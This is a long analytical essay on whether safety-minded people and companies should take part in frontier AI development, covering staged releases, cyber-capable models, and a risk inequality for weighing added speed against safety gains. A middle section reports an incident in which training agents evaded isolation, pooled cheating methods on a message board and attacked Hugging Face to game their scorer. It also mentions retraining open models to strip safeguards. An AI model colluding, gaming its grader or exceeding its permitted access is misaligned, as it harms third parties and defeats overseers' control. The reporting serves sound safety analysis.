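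In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen argues that defence often falls behind because it can advance only as fast as institutions act. In 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, through building materials, codes and alarms, because nobody can make a match that lights only harmless fires. He thinks that any deep understanding of nature is likewise impossible to limit to harmless uses. Biologists who learn how a virus avoids the immune system can use the knowledge for gene therapy, but someone else can use it for a weapon.

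Nielsen's example is Evo 2, an AI model that the Arc Institute trained on roughly 128,000 genomes. For safety, the institute excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model was very bad at generating human viruses. But the institute released the model openly, so anyone can train it further on the missing data, and gene-therapy researchers have a good reason to. He also cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open language model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents.

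These examples are strong evidence that safeguards on open models don't last. They are weaker evidence for his claim that a powerful, stably aligned AI is a contradiction in terms, because a company can keep a model on its own servers, where users can't retrain it so freely. Models with safeguards are still useful while their developers are ahead, but others will eventually build models without them, so the world has to be ready by then.

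*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the related objection that if everyone has access to powerful AI, defence has to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and it probably won't. If there are five such threats and an independent 90 percent chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all five is only 59 percent. This is a serious problem for relying on defence alone, but raising that chance is still worth a lot, and the paper acknowledges that defensive work may avoid some risks.

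### Pointing AI at better judgement

AI could also help people decide what to do about AI. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that some helpful applications could be developed meaningfully sooner. It recommends assistants that help people make sense of fast-moving events, tools that help groups work together, and applications aimed at particular risks. Automated negotiation, for instance, might help companies and countries find an alternative to racing that they all prefer.

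*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, explains how such a negotiator might work. A country sometimes has to reveal a secret to reach a good deal, which weakens its position if the talks fail. Two AI delegates could exchange the secrets, report only the agreed terms and forget the rest. Each side would still have to trust that the other's delegate had forgotten, so the arrangement would need some of the same verification as a treaty on chips.

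MacAskill and Moorhouse also want AI forecasters, fact-checkers and policy advisers in wide use before AI progress becomes extremely fast. They write that the order in which AI applications arrive is not fully inevitable, because companies choose which projects to fund. Some evidence suggests that such tools can help. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Follow-up work suggested that the effect came mainly from the relevant facts in GPT-4's responses. This is encouraging because facts are more useful for defending a true claim than a false one, though a propagandist can choose true facts selectively.

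MacAskill and Moorhouse think that getting a useful tool, such as one for forecasting, even a few months earlier could be enormously valuable if leaders make the big decisions in those months. They accept that later AI may make early work pointless in drug discovery, where software will soon overtake anyone who searches by hand today. They suggest gathering data now and removing the rules that stop civil servants in sensitive jobs from using the best models.

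Much of this work doesn't require building a frontier model. An outside team can build a fact-checker on an existing one, and a government can rewrite its own procurement rules. These proposals are therefore a better argument for working on applications than for joining the race to make models more capable. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest starting the period of rapid AI progress earlier so that its fastest phase is slower. This has the same weakness as other arguments from overhang, which is that an earlier start leaves less time to prepare and might not slow the fastest phase at all.

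### Stricter for models, faster for medicine

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory testing of the most powerful AI models and faster approval of AI-enabled medicines. Qualified outsiders would test the models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block any model that failed. Amodei thinks that new drugs would otherwise overwhelm a system that typically takes seven or eight years to approve one. Regulators could, for example, set standards now for when a computer simulation may replace an animal test.

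These reforms would speed up a benefit more clearly than they would speed up protection. Amodei says only that they "may help with biodefense". Even if regulators halved the process, a drug that entered it today would take about four years, while Gan's scenario lasts 18 months. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up computer-based research more than work that depends on slow experiments. AI could therefore help someone design a pathogen before it helps anyone finish a clinical trial. Protective gear and sensors, which Bostrom recommended in 2002, may be more useful in a short transition because they don't have to go through drug trials.

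Emergency approval could still save time. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a key American meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' notice. Shortening the notice period in advance would take little effort and wouldn't make AI more capable.

The proposal also weakens Bostrom's objection that people die while the world waits for better AI. If today's models can already suggest good drugs, faster approval would save some of those people without a more powerful model, so slowing frontier AI development would do less harm. Faster approval might also increase drug companies' spending on AI, and some of that money would go into building the next model. The stricter half of Amodei's proposal, a power to block releases, wouldn't necessarily offset this, because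 companies could still develop more capable models. His November principles come closer to offsetting it, since they also cover training and internal use.

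## Does early or staged release reduce harm?

Blocking a release reduces harm only if it matters who can use a model and when. OpenAI thinks it does, and has argued that developers should usually release models early. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described its plan to release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from each, so that people would always have more than one chance to get AGI right. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment.

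If OpenAI is right, a careful company can reduce harm by choosing when to release a model and to whom. But a release also brings revenue, attention and rivals, and some of the harms it causes are irreversible.

### How early release could help

Users find failures that testers miss. Suppose a chatbot does something harmful in one conversation in a million. If 100 testers each have 1,000 conversations with it, the chance that any of them will see the problem is only about 10 percent. Ten million public conversations would produce about ten examples, and the developer could fix the fault before building a stronger model. Public release is a good way to learn about failures that do little damage, such as invented quotations, but it's a terrible way to learn about ones that could kill thousands, because the developer learns of the failure only after it has happened.

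Early release also gives institutions a chance to adjust. OpenAI wrote that people and policymakers could try the systems, adapt the economy and introduce regulation while the stakes were fairly low. It thought planning without this experience was very difficult because most expert predictions had been wrong. If the public always has something close to the newest model, no large gap builds up between what AI can do and what voters think it can do. When people discover such a gap, they may rush to invest, much as developers may rush to use an overhang of chips.

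"Gradual" can mean taking smaller steps or taking more time, though. Ten small releases in a year give legislators more warning than one big release in December, but they don't slow development. They may even speed it up if they help pay for the next model. In its essay, OpenAI wanted both smaller steps and more time. It said that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and that companies would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

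The argument also assumes that each model resembles the one before. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that if AI improves continuously, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. If AGI arrives in one jump, they can only practise for it by treating today's systems with far more caution than those systems seem to need. Wide use of the current model won't reveal a danger that first appears in the next one.

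OpenAI said it would change its plans if release began to do more harm than good, for instance by empowering malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race. But it named no threshold, and because it makes money from releases, it has an incentive to conclude that the benefits still outweigh the harms.

### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it, but released only a smaller version. According to the technology site The Decoder, the company feared that people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive writing on a large scale. OpenAI released bigger versions over the following months and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

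OpenAI now treats its gradual release of GPT-2 as excessive caution by people who expected AGI to arrive in one jump. Miles Brundage, who used to lead its policy research, argues that the release was already a form of iterative deployment. He seems to be right, because at each stage OpenAI could see how people used the smaller model and stop if things went badly. The lack of misuse doesn't prove that the delay was a mistake, since a precaution can be reasonable even if the harm never happens. The delay also did little harm, because GPT-2 wasn't useful enough for many people to miss it.

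On 30 November 2022, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to anyone who signed up. Users soon found that it made things up and that clever wording could get around its refusals. Governments noticed ChatGPT too, and a year later Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test frontier models. ChatGPT wasn't the only reason, but it probably did more than essays to make politicians take AI seriously. This strongly supports OpenAI's claim that people adjust to AI by using it.

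Investors and rivals also reacted to ChatGPT, which owed some of its appeal to a method from safety research. The rushed launch may have given the public a good chatbot about 15 weeks early, while Christiano's and Habryka's estimates suggest that the release brought AGI forward by one to ten weeks. On these figures, people gained more weeks of warning from the early launch than they lost from AGI arriving sooner. This comparison is very rough, because neither man was estimating the effect of launching in November rather than March, and extra warning does little good unless people act on it.

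ChatGPT's launch also left the public behind the developer. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, a much better model, so even ChatGPT's first users were trying an outdated one.

### Mythos Preview: defenders first

By 2026, frontier models were good enough at hacking that Anthropic and OpenAI gave some defenders abilities they withheld from the public. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

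Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The aim was to fix important software before attackers had a similarly capable model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries and predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

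The partners learned that finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. By 22 May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Open-source projects had more trouble fixing flaws, because volunteers maintain much of the software. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75, or 14 percent. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

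The same update suggests that other factors mattered more for defence than withholding Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Those flaws may have been easier or less serious, but companies with a weaker model and their own engineers were still fixing many more flaws than volunteers working from Mythos Preview's reports.

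The May figures came early, since developers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. But Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that in November Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security company, found only 217 recorded fixes for 37,966 claimed flaws, or about 0.6 percent. The number of fixes is probably an undercount, because some developers fix flaws without announcing it. Some of the claimed flaws will also turn out to be harmless or imaginary. Even if the true number of fixes were ten times higher, more than nine in ten of the claimed flaws would remain unfixed.

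The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a fantastic PR move. He found something "fishy" in the data, objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that last point, keeping Mythos from the public achieved very little, because attackers could use other models. Anthropic's update cites Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. That is good evidence that the model was unusually dangerous, but Schneier could still be right about finding flaws, because the simulations tested the ability to carry out attacks.

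Restricted access also forces a choice between safety and coverage. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but by June it had given about 200 organisations access. If each has a 1 percent chance per year of letting an attacker use its access, the chance of at least one such leak in a year is 39 percent with 50 organisations and 87 percent with 200. The 1 percent is invented, but admitting more organisations makes any restricted release both more useful and less secure.

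A company can take back a model that runs on its own servers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a US government order on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply. It believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this method had revealed only minor, already known flaws. Nobody could have enforced a similar order against a model that people had downloaded. By October, Anthropic was offering vetted security professionals three levels of access to its models, including Mythos 5.1.

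### Astra: two versions of one release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public and to defenders at nearly the same time, but with different limits. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed it as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity abilities, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The wider rollout began two days later, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

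Only a small group of testers got the full cyber abilities at first. Fortune (2026) reports that they included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI wouldn't name them. Other defenders were to get the abilities later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests and might sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

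This arrangement lets the public get used to a powerful model without gaining access to its most dangerous skill, but only if the model reliably refuses harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with an attack, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that look for misuse and stricter limits for suspicious accounts.

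The restriction doesn't remove the commercial motive for release either. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees selling defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream. Vetted defenders are also customers whose payments help fund the next model.

### Twelve days to find, ten weeks to fix

The clearest success for the defenders-first approach came in PHP, an open-source programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites, and it didn't need Astra. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the foundation behind PHP had known about an underlying flaw since 2024 but couldn't work out how anyone might exploit it or how to fix it. At the foundation's request, the security firm Calif began checking PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026, and a Calif researcher found a way to exploit the flaw on 11 August.

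OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, named after the programme Calif was working under, describes how PHP's maintainers led the repair while OpenAI, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protection before the flaws became public. Someone disclosed the problem on 20 October, two days before the planned date, and the maintainers released the patches on 21 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that early attack code was already circulating by then.

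The defenders knew how to exploit the flaw about ten weeks before the public did, and they used almost all of that time. Websites that still run PHP 8.1 or older will get no official patch. Another security firm, Wiz, found both flaws independently, which suggests that skilled attackers could have found them too. It's also possible that nobody would ever have learned to exploit this flaw without AI. In that case, the head start was still valuable once such models existed, but building them in the first place looks less helpful.

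OpenAI has since committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber tools, focusing on organisations with few security resources. Given the Glasswing figures, funding the people who write and install the patches might do more good.

### The attack on Hugging Face

All of these choices concern a model's release, but the Hugging Face attack happened during OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI never meant to release the model that was mainly responsible.

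OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May, when agents in training began to communicate with one another and reach the internet, both of which OpenAI had meant to prevent. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realize its significance, so the company repaired the damaged system and resumed its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

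Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research then investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that on 8 July, OpenAI started testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. It had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. Some of the agents looked for ways to cheat, and one set up a message board to pool their findings. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

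About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. A few refused, but most joined in anyway. OpenAI says the attack was pointless because its scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to fool.

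The investigators saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they didn't examine the earlier training or check OpenAI's report. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The basic account is therefore fairly reliable, but the explanation of how training produced this behaviour relies mostly on OpenAI's statements.

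Keeping the model from the public could not have prevented this attack, because no member of the public was using it. The tests had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the setup it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise surrounding systems. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI improved that monitoring with the benefit of hindsight, so the second claim makes it look a little better than it is.

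These findings give iterative deployment some support. OpenAI says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch, and similar protections would probably have stopped or limited the attack if the company had used them in its tests. But the findings also suggest that delaying a release out of caution can leave everyone exposed for longer, if the company keeps running a powerful model internally with weaker safeguards than a product would have. This adds to the doubts about Bostrom's advice to pause before full deployment.

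### What a release decision can change

Staged release works best against misuse. It can deny criminals a tool for some months, and the PHP case shows that defenders can do a lot in ten weeks. The benefit disappears if rivals release something similar without safeguards, and it is small if nobody installs the fixes.

Early release also helps people prepare, though they don't always need access to a model for that. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview showed governments what AI could do without giving anyone new the ability to do it, and the public learned more about swarms of agents from the reports on Hugging Face than it would have from a product launch. Prompt disclosure can therefore prevent much of the hidden gap that OpenAI worried about in 2023. Disclosure works less well for jobs and schools, where people have to use a system for a while before they know what it will change.

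An agent that breaks out during training, or a thief who steals a model's weights, can do harm before the company decides whether to release the model. Competition can also speed up AI before a release, as it did when OpenAI reacted to the rumours about Claude. Only changes to development, such as better isolation, monitoring of training, or not building the model yet, can reduce these dangers. OpenAI now requires that the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored whenever the model uses tools in training or tests. It also paused some training after the attack, which protected people in a way that delaying a product could not.

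In a simulation based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI ran the test itself, for a failure it already knew about, and it soon shelved Astra's successor over a similar problem.

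## How should the improvement be weighed against the added speed?

A careful participant may make the transition safer but also bring it forward, and taking part reduces the danger only if the first effect is larger. Let H be the cumulative hazard if the participant stays out. Suppose taking part cuts H by a fraction d and brings the transition forward by m months, each of which adds v, the value of a month, to the hazard. Taking part then lowers the risk only if

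d·H > v·m

In Gan's main case, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, H is 1.39 and v is 0.083. Gan doesn't use these figures to judge participants; the calculations here are only illustrations based on them. A participant who speeds things up by three months adds 3 × 0.083 = 0.249 to the hazard. To make up for that, d must be more than 0.249/1.39, or about 18 percent. With the same three-month speedup, cutting the hazard by 25 percent would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent, while cutting it by only 10 percent would leave the probability higher, at about 78 percent.

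Surprisingly, this threshold hardly changes if AI is much less dangerous:

| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | H | v | Cut needed to make up for 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.39 | 0.083 | 18% |
| 25% | 0.29 | 0.017 | 18% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.0063 | 18% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.0031 | 18% |

In Gan's model, the value of a month is proportional to the total hazard, so each month of added speed cancels a cut of about 6 percent in that hazard, whatever its size. Two people who strongly disagree about the danger of AI could therefore still agree about whether a company does more good than harm, though not about how much is at stake if they're wrong.

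The length of the transition matters more, because another month with the current models is more dangerous when the same total hazard is spread over less time. Each month of added speed cancels a cut of about 3 percent if the transition would take nine months, 6 percent if it would take 18, and 7.5 percent if it would take 36.

The value v also holds only for small changes. By Gan's figures, the first four months of slowing down save an average of about 0.076 per month, and the first ten save about 0.065 per month. The inequality is reasonable for a participant who speeds up the transition by a few weeks or months, but it overstates the harm from one who speeds it up by a year. The inequality also assumes the participant's improvement doesn't reduce the extra danger created by the added speed. If the improvement cuts that danger by the same fraction as the rest, the threshold for three months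 of added speed falls from 18 to 15 percent.

A company that can make only its own models safer has a harder task. In Gan's model, each of the three companies accounts for a third of the hazard, so a company must cut its own third by more than half to make up for three months of added speed. Even perfectly safe models would make up for only about five and a half months. The company can count this improvement only if a less careful company would otherwise have taken its place, because if nobody would have, staying out would have removed that third of the hazard. A company that adds months of speed therefore probably needs to make its rivals safer too.

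### Counting what people gain from an earlier transition

So far, arriving a month earlier has counted only as a danger, but it could also bring cures sooner. Bostrom's figure of about five million deaths a month allows a rough estimate of this benefit. If the transition avoids catastrophe and prevents all of those deaths, arriving a month earlier would save about 0.06 percent of the people now alive.

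If we assume a catastrophe would kill everyone, we can subtract this benefit, 0.0006 per month, directly from v. Doing so makes almost no difference when the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. When the probability is 5 percent, the cut needed to make up for three months falls from 18 to about 15 percent. The lives saved outweigh the danger of speed only if the probability of catastrophe is about 1 percent or less.

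This calculation leaves out better living standards, which would favour speed, and future generations, who would lose everything in a catastrophe. It also favours speed by assuming that AI would stop all those deaths immediately.

### Who would otherwise have done the work?

Both d and m are differences from what would have happened without the participant. Suppose that other people would have supplied a share p of the improvement and a share q of the speed anyway. The condition becomes

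(1 − p)·d·H > (1 − q)·v·m

If other people would have supplied equal shares of the speed and the improvement (p = q), being replaceable makes a participant's effect smaller but can't turn a harmful effect into a good one. The argument that someone else would do the work helps a participant's case only if others would have supplied a larger share of the speed than of the improvement.

An engineer worried about safety who takes a job from an indifferent one might add little speed but make improvements that wouldn't have happened otherwise. If 90 percent of the speed would have come anyway but none of the improvement would, the improvement needed to outweigh the added speed falls to a tenth. But the jobs with the most opportunity to improve safety also attract many worried applicants, so the next applicant might have made much the same improvement.

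The career advisers at 80,000 Hours suspect that people overestimate how replaceable they are. A company's job offer is some evidence that the applicant will do better work than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that frontier companies don't have enough good people, so hiring one more increases the total work done. These points matter more for m than for d, because most of the work at these companies makes AI more capable.

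The size of the required improvement varies enormously between roles. These are the cuts needed on Gan's figures, with assumed amounts of added speed:

| Participant | Speed added | Cut in total hazard needed |
|---|---|---|
| Founder of a frontier company | 3 months | 18% |
| Unusually influential researcher | 4 days | 0.8% |
| Safety researcher | 1 day | 0.2% |
| Ordinary engineer | 2 hours | 0.02% |

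**A founder** can't easily argue that someone else would have done the same thing, because few people can raise enough money to start a frontier company. If someone with similar worries would have started the same company six months later, the founder's improvement and the added speed are both smaller. The founder has no reason to assume that only the speed would have come anyway. To outweigh the added speed, the improvement has to reach several companies.

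**An ordinary engineer** adds very little speed. An anonymous expert quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher adds about 1/6,000 to the field. If progress rises in proportion, an 18-month transition ends about two hours earlier.

The expert thought this harm was small compared with what a worried person could learn and later contribute to safety, but added that the argument doesn't apply to large companies or funders. Two hours still matters, because in Gan's main case it raises the probability of catastrophe by about six in 100,000. For eight billion people, that is as bad on average as certain disaster for half a million. The improvement needed to offset this is just as small, but an engineer who spends all day making models more capable may not achieve even that.

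**A safety researcher** has a much better chance of passing the test, since the job is to reduce the hazard. The main doubts are whether the research works and whether the next candidate would have done it equally well. A researcher who invents a method as commercially useful as RLHF may also speed up the transition by days instead of hours, and would then need to make a correspondingly larger improvement to pass.

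**A government** can slow every company at once with a single rule. This makes m negative and puts the right-hand side of the inequality below zero, so the rule reduces risk even if it improves nothing else. In Gan's model, a rule that lets all three companies use only 5 percent of their computing power for capability research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. No other company in the country can take over the work, so the main worry is foreign rivals. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders halted completely. A government that subsidises data centres to win a race makes m positive, so it needs an improvement large enough to offset the added speed.

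### Should worried people work at frontier companies?

80,000 Hours favours jobs at frontier companies that involve alignment, safety policies or protecting model weights from theft. It advises people to avoid work on making models more powerful, and most jobs in sales, marketing, fundraising and operations, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to want the whole company to succeed. Security work is probably good at almost any company, whereas the value of a communications job depends heavily on whether the company deserves a better reputation.

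This advice fits the inequality well. Stopping a thief from stealing a model removes a danger without making the next model arrive much sooner, while raising money for a bigger data centre mostly adds speed. One part of the advice is probably out of date. When 80,000 Hours last substantially updated the article, in August 2024, it wrote that work done after a model's main training was less likely to speed up transformative AI. Since then, companies have made a lot of progress by training models further in reasoning after that stage.

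Carlsmith made the case for joining Anthropic with more doubts than most. He thinks AI has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence. He still judged that Anthropic does more good than harm on average, and he feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. A frontier company can study dangerous behaviour in its own models, warn the public credibly and support good regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things.

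He acknowledges that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. If several hundred of them would have been at METR, in government or at universities, the world without Anthropic looks better than if they simply vanished. He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to do good things that would badly hurt its business.

Carlsmith doesn't think the decision to join depends on whether the company does net good. By default, an employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so working for a harmful company is usually harmful. But a particular job can have the opposite effect, and he knows people doing safety work he considers good at companies he thinks are worse than Anthropic. This is right up to a point, but each employee also makes the company a little more successful and attractive to others.

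People who advise against all of these jobs usually think d is close to zero, and someone who accepts that is right to stay away. Someone who thinks one more safety researcher would help will usually conclude that the help outweighs a day of added speed. Better estimates of the added speed therefore won't settle most of the disagreement about safety jobs.

Passing the test isn't enough reason to take a job if the applicant could do more good elsewhere. 80,000 Hours lists government institutes, think tanks, universities and independent testers as alternatives. It notes that government institutes struggle to match the companies' pay, so a good researcher who accepts lower pay may be harder to replace there. Carlsmith said that if he left Anthropic, it would most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere.

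### When many people reason the same way

Suppose 500 worried engineers each bring the transition forward by two hours, and each concludes that this is too little to matter. Together they bring it forward by about six weeks, and the total hazard would have to fall by 9 percent to make up for that. Each is right that their own effect is small, but a group can do a lot of harm if every member treats a small harm as zero.

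If each engineer instead compares honest estimates of the two hours and the improvement, adding up the choices causes less trouble. The remaining difficulty is that people's contributions overlap. The first safety researcher on a team may find an important flaw that the twentieth would also have found, so 20 researchers may achieve less than 20 times as much as one. Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about safety. They may come to think alike or hesitate to criticise the company, and one bad decision there could waste much of the field's talent. He decided to join anyway because he thought the work on Claude's character there suited him best.

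Some philosophers think a person should choose as if choosing for everyone who reasons similarly. This gives a worried founder a reason to stay out of the AI race, because other worried founders may stay out for the same reason. Carlsmith considers whether Anthropic should shut down on these grounds, treating the race as a dilemma that all the companies should escape together. He answers that some competitors would keep going whatever anyone else did. Those competitors don't reason similarly, so Anthropic can't count on them to stop when it does.

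His answer defends a company against the argument better than it defends the company's employees. Many of them know each other, read the same advice and share the same fears, so their choices are probably quite closely linked. When Coxon resigned, he asked other researchers to consider this kind of joint choice. Fortune (2026) quotes him asking whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he suggested that they call for different conditions instead.

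Employees can have a lot of power when they act together. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and he regained control after employees threatened to leave. That threat helped the chief executive, but one meant to slow the company down might be harder to organise. In a discussion of *What if AI safety employees unionised*, one reader doubted that many people would give up unvested stock options. Another replied that people do resign for ethical reasons but lose their bargaining power when they leave. Employees who make a believable threat to resign together could therefore achieve more than the same number resigning separately.

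### Estimates that suit the person making them

Participants have to estimate d and m, and the people best placed to do so often have a lot of money at stake. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. That makes his warning more credible than the same words from a shareholder, though his estimate of the danger could still be wrong.

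In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, one reader asked why someone who would help judge Claude's character was willing to own shares that might fall in value if he judged Claude unsafe. An Anthropic employee answered that the value of his shares hardly affected his decisions, and that his social surroundings and secure, high-status job were bigger sources of bias. Another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that influences them.

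Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real. He planned to take the shares for now, because of what he could donate and because the money would give him and his family more security and freedom, but to keep thinking about giving them up later. Paying safety staff entirely in cash would reduce this conflict, but if the companies didn't replace the lost shares with more cash, some good researchers would probably choose capability work instead.

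Advisers have ties to the companies too. 80,000 Hours recommends an article by Holden Karnofsky on how AI companies can reduce risk, and it discloses that he cofounded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president. The disclosure helps readers, but they still have to guess how much to discount the advice.

Even unbiased people can make this mistake. Suppose five people each consider founding a company that would add three months of speed. Each company would in fact cut the hazard by 15 percent, less than the 18 percent required. The founders estimate the cut honestly and independently, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Each has a 38 percent chance of overestimating enough to go ahead, so the chance that at least one of them does is 91 percent. Those who go ahead will expect a cut of 25 percent on average. The people who start such companies are therefore likely to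 be those who overestimated the good they would do.

### How large should the margin be?

William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after working on alignment there for three years, argued in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024) that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. He suggested that a benefit 1.1 times as large as the harm wouldn't justify the risk, but that one ten times as large might.

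A tenfold margin would rule out almost every new frontier company. A company that sped up AI by three months would have to cut the danger from AI by 180 percent, which is impossible. Even a company that removed all the danger could speed up AI by no more than about 1.7 months. A commenter objected that responsible people who followed this rule would never act, but admitted that it might still be a good rule. Saunders then withdrew the tenfold margin as applied to percentage points of extinction risk, and suggested requiring something more like 95 percent confidence in a net benefit, allowing for one's own bias.

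That is much more workable. In the example with five founders, 95 percent confidence would require an estimated cut of about 34 percent instead of 18 percent. The chance that one of them wrongly goes ahead would fall from 91 percent to about 12 percent. The founders would also turn down some companies that would have done good, which is a loss if less careful people start companies anyway.

The improvement should outweigh the added speed by a larger margin for steps that nobody can undo. A researcher can leave a job after six months, although their work and the example they set will have had some effect by then. A founder who changes their mind can resign, but the investors and employees will probably keep the company going. Publishing a model's weights is even harder to reverse. When the choice is reversible and the participant would learn a lot from trying, a small margin may be enough.

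### What to fix before taking part

A participant who waits until a crisis to decide what would justify stopping will have more to lose and less time to think. It would be better to write down in advance the expected improvement, the expected added speed, the best alternative, and the evidence that would show that the plan is wrong. For example, a company that expects rivals to copy its safety practices could name three practices and a date. If no rival had adopted them by then, the company would have to lower its estimate of d.

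It is hard to write stopping conditions for a company. In an interview quoted under Carlsmith's essay, Karnofsky, speaking for himself, said he wouldn't tie stopping to a fixed level of capability. He would want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would consider whether stopping would persuade governments and rivals to act or just make them laugh. This is a sensible way to think about the effects of a pause, but outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had broken such a rule. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause suggests that even a clear rule needs outside enforcement.

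As Gan describes it, the AI Futures Project's proposal would bar any frontier company from imposing more than a set amount of existential risk in any month, for example 1 percent, as judged by third-party assessors. This limit is stricter than it sounds near the end of the transition, because in Gan's main case three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, or roughly 12 percent a month for each of the three companies.

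But a monthly limit doesn't control the total risk. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the probability of catastrophe would be about 42 percent. Keeping the total to 10 percent would require a limit of about 0.2 percent a month for each company. Gan also points out that pausing later can't make up for a month in which a company exceeded the limit, so the assessors must be able to act before a dangerous step.

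Assessors can only estimate this risk, and two honest teams might disagree by a factor of ten. A company should therefore add conditions that are easier to check:

- It won't spend more than a stated share of its computing power on capability research.
- It will wait a stated number of days before using a new model to develop the next one.
- It will stop training if its monitoring fails or its outside evaluators lose access.

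Evaluators with access to the company's records could check the first two directly, if they are allowed to publish what they find. A funder could put the same conditions into an investment contract and release the money in stages.

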